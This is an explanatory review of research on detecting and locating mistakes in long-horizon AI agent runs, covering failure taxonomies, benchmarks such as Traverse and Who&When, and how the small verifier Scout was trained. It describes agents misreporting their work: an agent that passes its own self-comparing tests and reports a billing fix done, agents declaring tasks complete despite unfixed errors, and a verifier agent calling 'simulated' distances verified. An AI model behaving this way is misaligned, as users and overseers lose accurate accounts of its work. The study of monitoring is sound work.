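# Can cheap, reliable failure detection let long-horizon agents learn from their own mistakes?

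## What does it mean for an agent to learn from its own mistakes?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as commands or tool calls, and reading the results. Developers use agents to repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data, and a single job can take hundreds of actions. An agent that goes wrong early often continues to the end and delivers work that looks finished. People cannot check every action in such long records, so researchers have begun to train other models to do it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that cheap checking could let agents learn from their own mistakes. That suggestion is hard to assess without distinguishing learning from the other ways an agent, or the people running it, can respond to a mistake.

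### A run that goes wrong at step 7

The model runs inside a harness, the software that builds its context (the text the model reads before each action), runs its tools and ends the run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete more than the model does.

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a billing program that gets some invoice totals wrong by a cent. The full record of the attempt is called a trajectory, or run. It is made up of steps, each with a thought, the action that follows from it, and the observation that the environment returns. In steps 1 to 6, the agent lists the files, reads the code and queries the database, where the stored totals are already wrong. At step 7, the agent thinks the fault is in the code that prints invoices. It edits that code to adjust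 the last digit, and the observation is only "file saved". Over the next 32 steps, it builds on the edit by changing two other files to match, writing tests that compare printed totals with one another, and cleaning up some formatting. At step 40, it runs its tests, which all pass, and reports that the job is done, although the database still holds the wrong amounts.

Step 7 is the first mistake, the earliest step in the run that a careful reviewer would label incorrect. Rahman and colleagues label a step incorrect only if it is a decision that changes something (reading a file doesn't count), is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and takes the task away from any path that could still solve it. The edit at step 7 qualifies, since the agent had already seen wrong totals in the database and no change to the printing code could correct them. Step 40 looks fine by itself, because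 good programmers run the tests before reporting. Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when an unsuccessful run ends on a correct-looking step like this one.

### Why length matters

If a run needs all *n* of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.99, a 10-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step run about 37% and a 200-step run about 13%. To raise the 100-step run's success rate to 80%, the error rate would have to fall from one step in 100 to about one in 450.

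The formula is useful for intuition but wrong in at least two respects. First, it treats mistakes as independent, and real mistakes cluster. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one; for computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. An average error rate is therefore misleading about how many runs have no mistakes. If the two software-engineering rates held at every step, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. Independent errors at that rate would leave roughly 25% of 28-step runs (the average length of the study's software runs) without a mistake. With clustering, the share is about 43%, because roughly the same number of mistakes falls in fewer runs. A run with any mistakes has about 2.3 on average, compared with 1.8 if errors were independent.

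The formula also assumes that every mistake is fatal, but agents sometimes recover and solve the task anyway. In Rahman and colleagues' data, this happened in about three in ten of the runs that contained a mistake. Suppose that in the same 100-step run, with its 1% error rate, something catches and repairs half of all mistakes before they do damage. The effective error rate falls to 0.5%, and the run succeeds about 61% of the time instead of 37%, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes. This is the basic appeal of failure detection, though the calculation assumes that catching a mistake leads to a repair.

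METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run an agent on the same tasks, and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. Both measure difficulty in human working time, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon also differs from the horizon of a task, which Chen and colleagues define as the number of decisions or actions the task requires.

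The latest time horizon estimates are large and uncertain. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had just added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon is given in *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert) as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people at least 16 hours. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one human work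 week, presumably on the 50% measure. Even first-hand estimates are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. In the same reanalysis, the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%.

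The 80% horizon can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older model that METR measured in December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, the formula *p*ⁿ would put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. Some of the discrepancy may come from METR's method, which fits a curve with only two parameters and can produce a lower 80% figure when a model does better on the hardest tasks (METR, 2026). Noise in the human times probably exaggerates the gap as well. METR (2026) tentatively estimates that, for frontier models, corrections would lower the 50% horizon by about 30% and raise the 80% horizon by about 20%, which would still leave the two much further apart than the formula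 predicts.

Some of the gap is probably real, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an agent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Catching a mistake may well rescue a run on a task where the agent sometimes succeeds, but an agent that always fails a task may lack some ability that error reports can't give it.

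Benchmark tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic checks, which ordinary work mostly lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had at least doubled since March.

### Four abilities and three uses

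When people say an agent "catches its mistakes", they may mean any of four abilities. Failure detection is deciding whether a run has gone wrong. The company's accountant can do this for the invoice run by looking at one wrong total in the database, without opening the record of the run. Failure localisation is identifying the step where the run went wrong, here step 7. Repair is getting the task done after all, for instance by rollback, which means restoring the state before step 7 and continuing from there. The fourth ability is doing better on later tasks. For example, when the payroll program shows a similar fault next month, the agent corrects the calculation and leaves the printing code alone.

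None of these guarantees the next. The accountant knows that the invoices are wrong but doesn't know where to roll back to. An agent told that "step 7 was wrong" may return to step 6 and make a different bad edit. An agent that repairs the billing program perfectly may start its next run, on payroll, with nothing carried over from the billing run.

A working detector, meaning a model or program that flags failures, has three main uses. First, it can stop the agent or send it back during a run, while the run can still succeed. Second, it can choose among finished runs. In best-of-*N* selection, the agent attempts a task *N* times and a verifier, which is a model or program that scores steps or runs, picks the attempt with the highest score. Third, people can use its findings to change the agent, either through memory, where the harness stores a note about the failure and adds it to the context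 of later tasks, or through training, which changes the model itself.

In the strict sense, an agent learns from a failure only if the failure changes the agent, so that it behaves differently on a new task than it would have if the failure had never happened. Stopping a run at step 8 or discarding the worst of five attempts does not count, because the same agent begins the next task. A long context is not enough either. Chen and colleagues distinguish long context, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, from long-term memory, the persistence of information across steps or sessions. An agent may still have step 7 in its context at step 40 but start the next session with no memory of the run.

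If a detector fixed permanently into the harness doubles the success rate, the system is more useful to a customer whether or not the agent learns. But the customer still has reason to care about learning, because the costs differ. Five attempts cost about five times as much as one, on every task, indefinitely, while a lesson the agent retains can keep helping without further checking. A company that bought an agent expecting it to improve with experience would also be disappointed if it made the step 7 mistake every month, even if the detector reliably caught it.

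### Scoring a detector and rewarding an agent

Suppose 40 of 100 finished runs failed, and a detector flags 50 runs, including 30 of the failures. Its recall, the share of failures it flags, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its precision, the share of flags that are real failures, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its false-alarm rate on runs, the share of healthy runs it flags, is 20 out of 60, or 33%. Precision depends on how common failure is. If only 10 of the 100 runs had failed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 20%.

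For a detector that works during a run, the false-alarm rate per step matters most because false alarms compound. By the same compounding formula as before, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of healthy steps has a 55% chance of raising at least one false alarm over a healthy 40-step run, assuming independent errors. If every alarm triggers a rollback, more than half of healthy runs of that length will be interrupted unnecessarily.

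In reinforcement learning, developers score an agent's behaviour and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final result. If the invoice run ends with a check of the database, all 40 steps get a 0, including the six sound steps at the start. If the only check is the agent's own tests, all 40 steps get a 1, and training makes the bad edit more likely next time. A process reward scores individual steps, for example giving 1 to each of steps 1 to 6 and 0 to step 7. Chen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly use step-level signals because a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. However, a process reward depends on an accurate verifier. A verifier with many false alarms would penalise sound steps and teach the agent to avoid them. Chen and colleagues also warn that the step-level signals used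 for training and evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, in which case an agent could score better on both without being better at the work.

### The claim under test

Rahman and colleagues claim that a small, inexpensive model can learn to locate the first mistake in a long run better than much larger general-purpose models, and that using it to choose among an agent's attempts raises task success. They conclude that locating errors inexpensively is a foundation for more trustworthy agents that learn from their own mistakes.

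For the conclusion to hold in full, several links have to hold:

1. Long runs fail, often enough to matter, because of a mistake at an identifiable step.
2. A cheap model can find that step reliably, including on kinds of task it did not see in training.
3. It can do so while the run is still going, with few enough false alarms that people leave it switched on.
4. An agent that receives the warning can repair the run.
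5. Located mistakes, through memory or training, make the agent better at later tasks.
6. The agent's higher success rate reflects work that people can rely on, and not a greater skill at passing checks.

An agent could learn from its mistakes even if live detection and repair both failed, because developers could train it on mistakes they had located in finished runs. Live detection could also save many runs without the agent learning anything.

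The paper's evidence covers only part of the list. Rahman and colleagues measured how runs fail, how well Scout, the small verifier they trained, locates mistakes, and what happens when Scout chooses among finished runs. They suggest correction during a run and step-level rewards for training as possible future uses, and write that an agent able to locate its own failures "is an agent that can learn from them". A gain from choosing among finished runs is good evidence that Scout's scores are informative, but it cannot show that an agent would use them any better than the agent in the invoice example used the wrong totals it had seen.

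## How do long runs go wrong, and do agents notice?

The case for failure detection assumes that runs fail because an agent makes one identifiable mistake, overlooks it, and builds on it until the end. The most detailed evidence for this comes from Rahman and colleagues, who analysed 2,518 runs on three benchmarks. In 565 of them, agents tried to resolve reported problems in real software repositories (SWE-bench). In 1,851, which the study classes as computer use, agents did varied tasks by typing commands into a terminal (Terminal-Bench). In the other 102, agents analysed biology data (BixBench).

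### Who labelled the mistakes

People located the mistakes, and language models classified them. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, a third resolved disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that stayed unresolved. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one. That is good for a judgement this difficult, though two careful readers still picked different steps in a fair number of runs. On the science runs, the annotators could also see a language model's suggestions. They had instructions to check every step themselves, but the suggestions may still have made them more likely to agree.

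For software and computer use, Rahman and colleagues took the runs and their step labels from existing datasets, then checked and standardised the labels. One of those datasets comes from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). In failed runs, Li and colleagues worked backwards from the failing test to the earliest decision that led to it. In solved runs, they marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later reversed. If Rahman and colleagues kept those marks, some of the runs they count as recoveries contained a harmless detour but no mistake that needed repair.

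Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs, using a scheme of 10 families and 88 narrower types. Ten of the types never occurred. A second Gemini model agreed with it reasonably well on the families (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the types (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues draw conclusions only from the families. The classification mostly describes terminal work, since about nine in ten of the incorrect steps in their labelled data come from computer use.

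### Root and downstream mistakes

A root mistake is a new error, while a downstream mistake results from an earlier one. In the invoice example, the edit to the printing code at step 7 is a root mistake, and the tests that compare printed totals with one another are downstream of it.

The most common mistakes usually follow from earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeats of something that has already failed, make up 45% of all mistakes. Only 35% of faulty actions are root mistakes, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes, such as false assumptions and wrong diagnoses. Reasoning and planning together account for 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes, while actions account for 24% of first mistakes. A monitor that counted rejected commands would therefore find many mistakes, but usually some time after the run began to go wrong.

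Memory faults make up only 1.2% of Rahman and colleagues' total, which is surprising given how often people blame forgetting when long runs fail. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in four domains and found that success dropped sharply beyond a length that varied by domain. They attribute 27.5% of failures to memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions combined. This figure is hard to compare with the 1.2% because their categories apply to whole runs and can overlap, and because Rahman and colleagues count false assumptions as reasoning faults. Wang, Bai and colleagues also checked their language-model judge against human labels on only 40 runs.

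Rahman and colleagues report that root mistakes fall from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, as downstream mistakes accumulate. The clustering of mistakes described earlier is consistent with mistakes causing later ones but doesn't prove it. Suppose nine in ten runs have a 1% chance of error at every step and the tenth has a 50% chance, with no step influencing the next. Pooled, these runs would show an error 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one, which is close to what Rahman and colleagues measured in software. Some of the clustering may therefore come from tasks that were too hard for the agent from the start, and undoing the first mistake would do little for those runs.

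The first mistake doesn't always come early, either. In the runs with mistakes that Rahman and colleagues chose for their benchmark, the median first mistake comes at step 7 in computer use, where the median run has 24 steps, and at step 14 in software, where the median run has 23. A perfect detector could therefore save less of a typical software run than of a typical computer-use run.

### What agents do after the first mistake

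Among runs with a first mistake, 69.5% never solved the task. In 38.5%, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong, and in 72.6% the agent carried on without correcting the mistake, for example by making new ones or declaring the task done. All three happened in 13.7% of runs. Rahman and colleagues call this combination the failure signature, but that name implies a more unified pattern than the numbers support, since about 19% of runs would show all three if they were unrelated.

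Agents that noticed a mistake had usually just received an error message. When nothing had visibly gone wrong, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Most failures are also silent, meaning that the run ends on a step that looks correct. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs are silent (83.5% elsewhere in the paper). However, this includes the roughly 43% of failed runs in which annotators found no incorrect step, which are silent by definition. Among failed runs with a labelled mistake, about 71% are silent.

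### Why software agents recover more often

The two larger domains look very different in Rahman and colleagues' data:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Task solved when the agent noticed the mistake | 76% | 18% |
| Task solved when the agent did not notice | 76% | 16% |

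Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved most of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the environment. A bad edit to a repository often produces a failing test or an error trace that helps locate the fault, and a passing test then confirms the fix. The agent can repair the code without recognising that its earlier reasoning was wrong. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but had fewer such checks, so they often could not tell whether a fix had worked. In the invoice example, a single test against the database would probably have helped more than a general suspicion that something was wrong.

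This explanation is plausible, but the domains differ in more than feedback. Terminal tasks range from system administration to security, and many may be harder. Some software runs used OpenHands, a harness whose records leave out the agent's reasoning. If an agent noticed a mistake in one of those runs, the record wouldn't show it, which could inflate the 76% unless the study excluded those runs. Mislabelled detours could also inflate the recovery rate, especially in software, where 44% of solved runs contain a flagged mistake, compared with 23% in computer use. The science agents mostly missed their mistakes and failed to recover, but only 38 science runs contained a labelled mistake.

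The most awkward result for failure detection is that, within each domain, noticing a failure made almost no difference to whether the agent recovered. Pooling the domains would make noticing look harmful. A rough calculation from the paper's counts gives a pooled recovery rate of about a quarter for agents that noticed and nearly a half for those that didn't. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, because most of the agents that noticed were doing computer use, where few runs recover at all. Rahman and colleagues rightly report the domains separately.

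Noticing a mistake could still help an agent recover, despite the equal recovery rates. Agents probably notice severe mistakes more readily than minor ones, and severe mistakes are harder to repair, so the comparison could hide a real benefit. But the result counts against the assumption that an agent will fix a mistake once it knows something is wrong.

Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery, self-detection and the contrast between domains "directional" because the samples are smaller than those behind the rest of the study. The preprint is also unfinished, with bracketed placeholders where some results should be, including a note that the recovery and cross-domain analyses are pending. The introduction gives a total of 2,620 runs, which matches the sum you get if you count the 102 science runs twice. The 72% recovery rate for software can't be an average of 76% and 76%, so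 either the two calculations used different runs or one of them is wrong. Corrections of this size wouldn't eliminate the broad contrast between software and computer use, but the individual percentages may change.

The evidence is also getting old, since the software and computer-use runs came from five 2025-generation models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Newer agents fail less often and may make different kinds of mistakes.

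### Between noticing and recovering

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed failures more closely. It covers 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and made the final decisions. The results are not an independent check on Rahman and colleagues, since 71.4% of the runs came from the *CodeTracer* collection.

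In the failed runs, the error that determined the eventual failure came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, an agent tried at step 2 to move into a repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there.

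Signs of trouble were about as common in failed runs (72%) as in solved ones (74%), which complicates the idea that terminal agents fail for lack of feedback. But agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of solved runs and only 37% of failed ones. Part of that gap comes from how Zhao and colleagues measured it. In failed runs, they counted responses only up to the point after which they saw no further recovery, a median of one step after the decisive error. In solved runs, they counted responses until the end of the run.

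The failed runs also suggest why agents so often notice a mistake but don't recover from it. In 24% of these runs, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem after the point of no recovery. These agents knew that something was broken but had misdiagnosed the cause, and they typically continued for another 21 steps. Their repair attempts account for 39% of all steps taken after recovery became impossible. Agents stopped promptly in only 18% of failed runs. Rahman and colleagues' analysis would count an agent repairing the wrong problem as having noticed its mistake. Such an agent would learn nothing new from a simple warning that the run had gone wrong, and needs to know what the mistake was.

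Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of decisive errors as misuse of information that the agent had or could have checked, and 32.8% as a lack of knowledge or skill. Li and colleagues similarly found that agents in unsolved runs still found relevant facts but did less with them. Exploration was almost as useful as in solved runs, but the share of ineffective steps was higher (40% compared with 22%) and the share of correct changes was lower (21% compared with 30%).

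### Evidence that no agent used

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for unused evidence in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and exchange messages. Most of the tasks were research questions. In the 88 runs from their main source, a public collection called Who&When, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run.

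In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), agents received the evidence but did not act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued unchanged. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

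In 34 runs, the agent responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The finding that no response worked is weaker than it sounds, because the sample contains only failures. If a response had removed the faulty state, the run would often have been solved and so left out of the study. Sampling only failures also exaggerates how often agents ignore evidence in general. Claude did all the annotation, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have no figures for how well its labels agree with human ones. Claude read each complete run knowing that it had failed, so it could recognise contradictions more easily than an agent in the middle of the task.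 The study is stronger evidence that failed runs often contain useful information than that agents are incapable of using it.

### Is there always one step to find?

Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their estimates of where each fault originated with the human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 runs from Who&When. The two matched in 40 runs. The origin came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the decisive mistake is the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while the origin is the earliest point at which the run's state went wrong. When the origin came earlier, it was usually because a plan or a list of supposed facts already contained a false assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. An agent told to redo only the decisive step could easily repeat the mistake, because the assumption would still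 be in its plan.

Rolling the agent back further wouldn't always help. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the origin would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, they thought the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have gone wrong again. They did not test these judgments by rerunning the agents.

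Some failures in the collection did not come from an agent's decision. In 26 of its 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system with one lead agent and several specialists, the model provider's content filter blocked the lead agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a specialist in 21 of those 25, so a locator could score well on these runs by attributing failures to the wrong part of the system. These counts come from a text search of the raw records and don't depend on Claude's annotation.

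Failures with no decisive mistake are the larger difficulty. Rahman and colleagues found 588 of them, about 43% of all failed runs and half of the failed software runs. They call these failures diffuse and describe them as building up gradually from several weak decisions. The labels show only that the annotators found no step that met the definition of a mistake. The annotators may have missed a mistake in some of these runs. In others, the agent may have been unable to do the task, or a faulty test may have rejected a good solution. Whatever the explanation, a model trained on these labels would have no step to report for such runs.

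In 343 runs, agents made at least one mistake but still solved the task, and a looser definition of a mistake would raise that number. Only 23% of the solved computer-use runs in Rahman and colleagues' data contain a flagged mistake, but Zhao and colleagues studied many similar runs on the same benchmark and found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of the solved runs. A detector that halted an agent at every real mistake would therefore interrupt many runs that would have succeeded, even if it never raised a false alarm.

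## Can a model find the step where a finished run went wrong?

People take a long time to find the mistake in a finished run, even though this should be the easiest kind of run to check because they can see everything that followed from the mistake. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three specialists labeled 184 failed runs, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. The labeled runs make up Who&When, the collection of failed multi-agent runs mentioned earlier, which is also used to test whether language models can do the same job.

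### Early results on Who&When

CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each question, produced 126 of the runs, none longer than 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. For each run, a model has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure.

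Their headline figures, 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent at fault and 14.2% in naming the step, come from different methods. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o in three ways and averaged each method's results over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the question. When GPT-4o read the whole record at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 8.7% of the time, worse than picking a step at random (11.6%). When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first that looked wrong, it named the right step 14.2% of the time but the right agent only 32% of the time. When it repeatedly narrowed the record to the half it judged to contain the mistake, its results were in between.

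Going step by step also used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), about 88,000 per run on the long runs, compared with 17,000 for reading everything at once. Naming the agent first and then checking only that agent's steps raised step accuracy on these runs to 12.3%, but used 149,000 tokens.

Although all three methods were usually wrong about individual runs, they correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often across the long runs. That can help a developer decide which part of a system to fix first.

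Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones. The paper calls their advantage over small open models on long runs modest, but none of the small models exceeded 11%. Judging from the percentages, the test included only 28 long runs, so one run changes a score by 3.6 points and the ranking of the five models means little. Some of the models may also have seen the labels in training, since these have been public since 2025. Even with these caveats, the 14.2% figure clearly no longer describes what models can do.

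### Frontier models on longer runs

Traverse, the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their labelled runs, is larger than Who&When and closer to ordinary agent work. It contains 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps, with 600 runs from software engineering, 721 from computer use and 102 from science. A judge, a general-purpose model prompted to check the run, must name the first mistake or answer that there isn't one. Every run in Who&When failed, so a judge there never sees a run without a mistake.

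Rahman and colleagues tested six judges. For runs with a labelled mistake, the table gives the percentage in which each judge identified the exact step, came within three steps of it, or flagged any mistake at all.

| Judge | Software: exact | Software: within 3 | Software: flagged | Computer use: exact | Computer use: within 3 | Computer use: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 | 46 | 71 | 30 | 53 | 97 |
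| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 31 | 62 | 32 | 54 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 17 | 32 | 25 | 42 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 49 | 82 | 32 | 54 | 98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 | 31 | 66 | 28 | 47 | 92 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19 | 32 | 74 | 23 | 40 | 84 |

The best judges pick the exact step 26.8% of the time in software and 32.3% in computer use. They come within three steps about half the time. In a run of 24 steps, which is typical here, a random guess would come that close a little over a quarter of the time, so the best judges locate the error better than chance but not precisely.

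The exact scores combine two abilities: detecting that a run contains a mistake and naming the step where it occurred. Claude Opus 4.6 does worst in software largely because it flags only 32% of the runs with mistakes. When it does flag one, it names the right step about 23% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The judges did better on science, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 24 of 38 runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to shorter runs, since the median science run with a mistake has fewer than 10 steps. The comparison within each domain that would support this explanation is only a placeholder in the preprint. On Who&When, however, Zhang and colleagues found that step accuracy fell to almost zero in runs of more than 90 steps.

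Among these six judges, the larger models have no consistent advantage, which is consistent with Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that scale does not give models the ability to locate failures. The conclusion is less convincing as a prediction about later models. General-purpose models have improved on Who&When since GPT-4o, which suggests that they are acquiring the skill, and all the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Zheng and colleagues tested are newer than the ones in the table.

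### Is detection really easier?

A judge that can't locate where a run went wrong may still detect that it did. Rahman and colleagues conclude that detection is far easier than localisation. The best detection scores, measured by F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), are 69.9% in software (GPT-5.5) and 88.2% in computer use (Claude Opus 4.6).

Those scores are less impressive than they look, because F1 depends on how common mistakes are. About 51% of the software runs in Traverse contain a labelled mistake, so a judge that flagged every run without reading it would have 51% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67.5%. In computer use, where 75% of runs contain a mistake, the same rule would score 85.7%. The best judge in each of these two domains beats the rule by less than three points. Five of the six judges score below it in software, and two do in computer use. The best judge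 is clearly ahead only in science, where it scores 80% and the rule would score 54%.

Recall and false-alarm rates are more informative. In software, GPT-5.5 flags 82% of the runs with a mistake, but its precision implies that it also flags about 55% of those without one. Claude Opus 4.6 flags 32% of the runs with a mistake and 17% of those without one. The models don't differ this way in every domain, though Rahman and colleagues present them as having opposite biases, with GPT-5.5 flagging too much and Opus too little. In computer use, both flag too much, with false-alarm rates of about 80% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for Opus. In science, Opus raises no false alarms and misses 42% of the runs with mistakes. A judge's bias in one domain therefore doesn't reliably predict its bias in another. If the judge returns only a step number, its user also has no threshold to adjust.

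Some of the false alarms may be real failures. Traverse counts the diffuse failures described earlier as correct runs because annotators found no mistake in them, so a judge that flags one is scored as raising a false alarm. The paper's counts imply that about 14 of the 64 "correct" science runs are failures of this kind.

### How Scout learned to label steps

Scout started as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. Rahman and colleagues trained it on 1,904 software and computer-use runs and kept science out of the training data.

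The human labels mark whether each step is correct but include no reasons. To supply them, the team gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and asked for a step-by-step analysis. A program compared the verdicts in the analysis with the labels, and Gemini tried again until they matched. The final verdicts therefore agree with the human labels, but the reasons may still be wrong, because a model that already knows the verdict can write a plausible justification for it.

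Scout first learned to imitate these analyses through supervised training. It then trained on its own analyses with a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Scout wrote four analyses of the same run, and each was rewarded for agreeing with the labels. Training made analyses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all four got the same reward, Scout learned nothing from that run.

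This makes the choice of reward important. Suppose a run has 30 steps, 27 correct and 3 incorrect, which is close to the proportion in the training data. A reward that required all 30 labels to match would almost always be zero. An obvious alternative is to average the recall on the correct steps (*R*c) and the recall on the incorrect steps (*R*i).

| Scout's labels | *R*c | *R*i | Average | Product |
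|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Every step incorrect | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Catches 1 mistake, wrongly flags 10 steps | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Catches 2 mistakes, wrongly flags 3 steps | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, a Scout that calls every step correct scores 0.50. A first attempt that catches one mistake but wrongly flags ten sound steps scores 0.48, so training would push Scout back towards never flagging anything. With the product, never flagging scores 0 and the same first attempt scores 0.21, so training would favor the attempt. Rahman and colleagues compare calling everything correct to the over-flagging they saw in frontier judges, but it is the opposite error, and closer to what Claude Opus 4.6 does in software.

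The product has its own weakness. A verifier that knew nothing and flagged half the steps at random would get 0.25 on average, which is better than silence. A separate rule for runs without a labelled mistake discourages this, since any flag in such a run reduces the step score to zero. The full reward is

*r* = 0.7 × (step score) + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0).

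The second term helps early in training. If none of the four analyses identifies a real mistake, all the products are zero, but an analysis still gets 0.3 for marking the run as containing a mistake.

Neither term gives special weight to the first mistake. Computer-use runs with a mistake contain 7.5 incorrect steps on average. In a run with eight, if Scout missed the first and caught the other seven without a false alarm, it would get a reward of 0.91 but still give the wrong answer to Traverse's question. Training on all the steps gives Scout more to learn from, but it rewards finding the mistakes that follow from the first almost as much as finding the first itself.

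The rule for clean runs also means that Scout gets its highest reward on a diffuse failure by finding nothing wrong with it. By the paper's counts, the full set of 2,416 runs from which the team drew the training data includes roughly 570 such failures. Scout is therefore learning to reproduce the annotators' labels rather than to predict failure.

### How accurate is Scout?

Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 runs held out of training, 133 of them with a mistake, and on the unseen science runs. They write that Scout locates the first mistake far better than the frontier judges, avoids their biases, and carries the skill over to science. However, neither the preprint's text nor its tables give Scout's localisation scores on either set, so the size of the advantage is unknown, as is how much of it came from each stage of training.

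The tests are also small. If Scout had found the exact step in half of the 133 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±8.5 percentage points. For the 38 science runs with a mistake, it would be about ±16 points, so a modest lead over GPT-5.5 in science could easily be due to chance.

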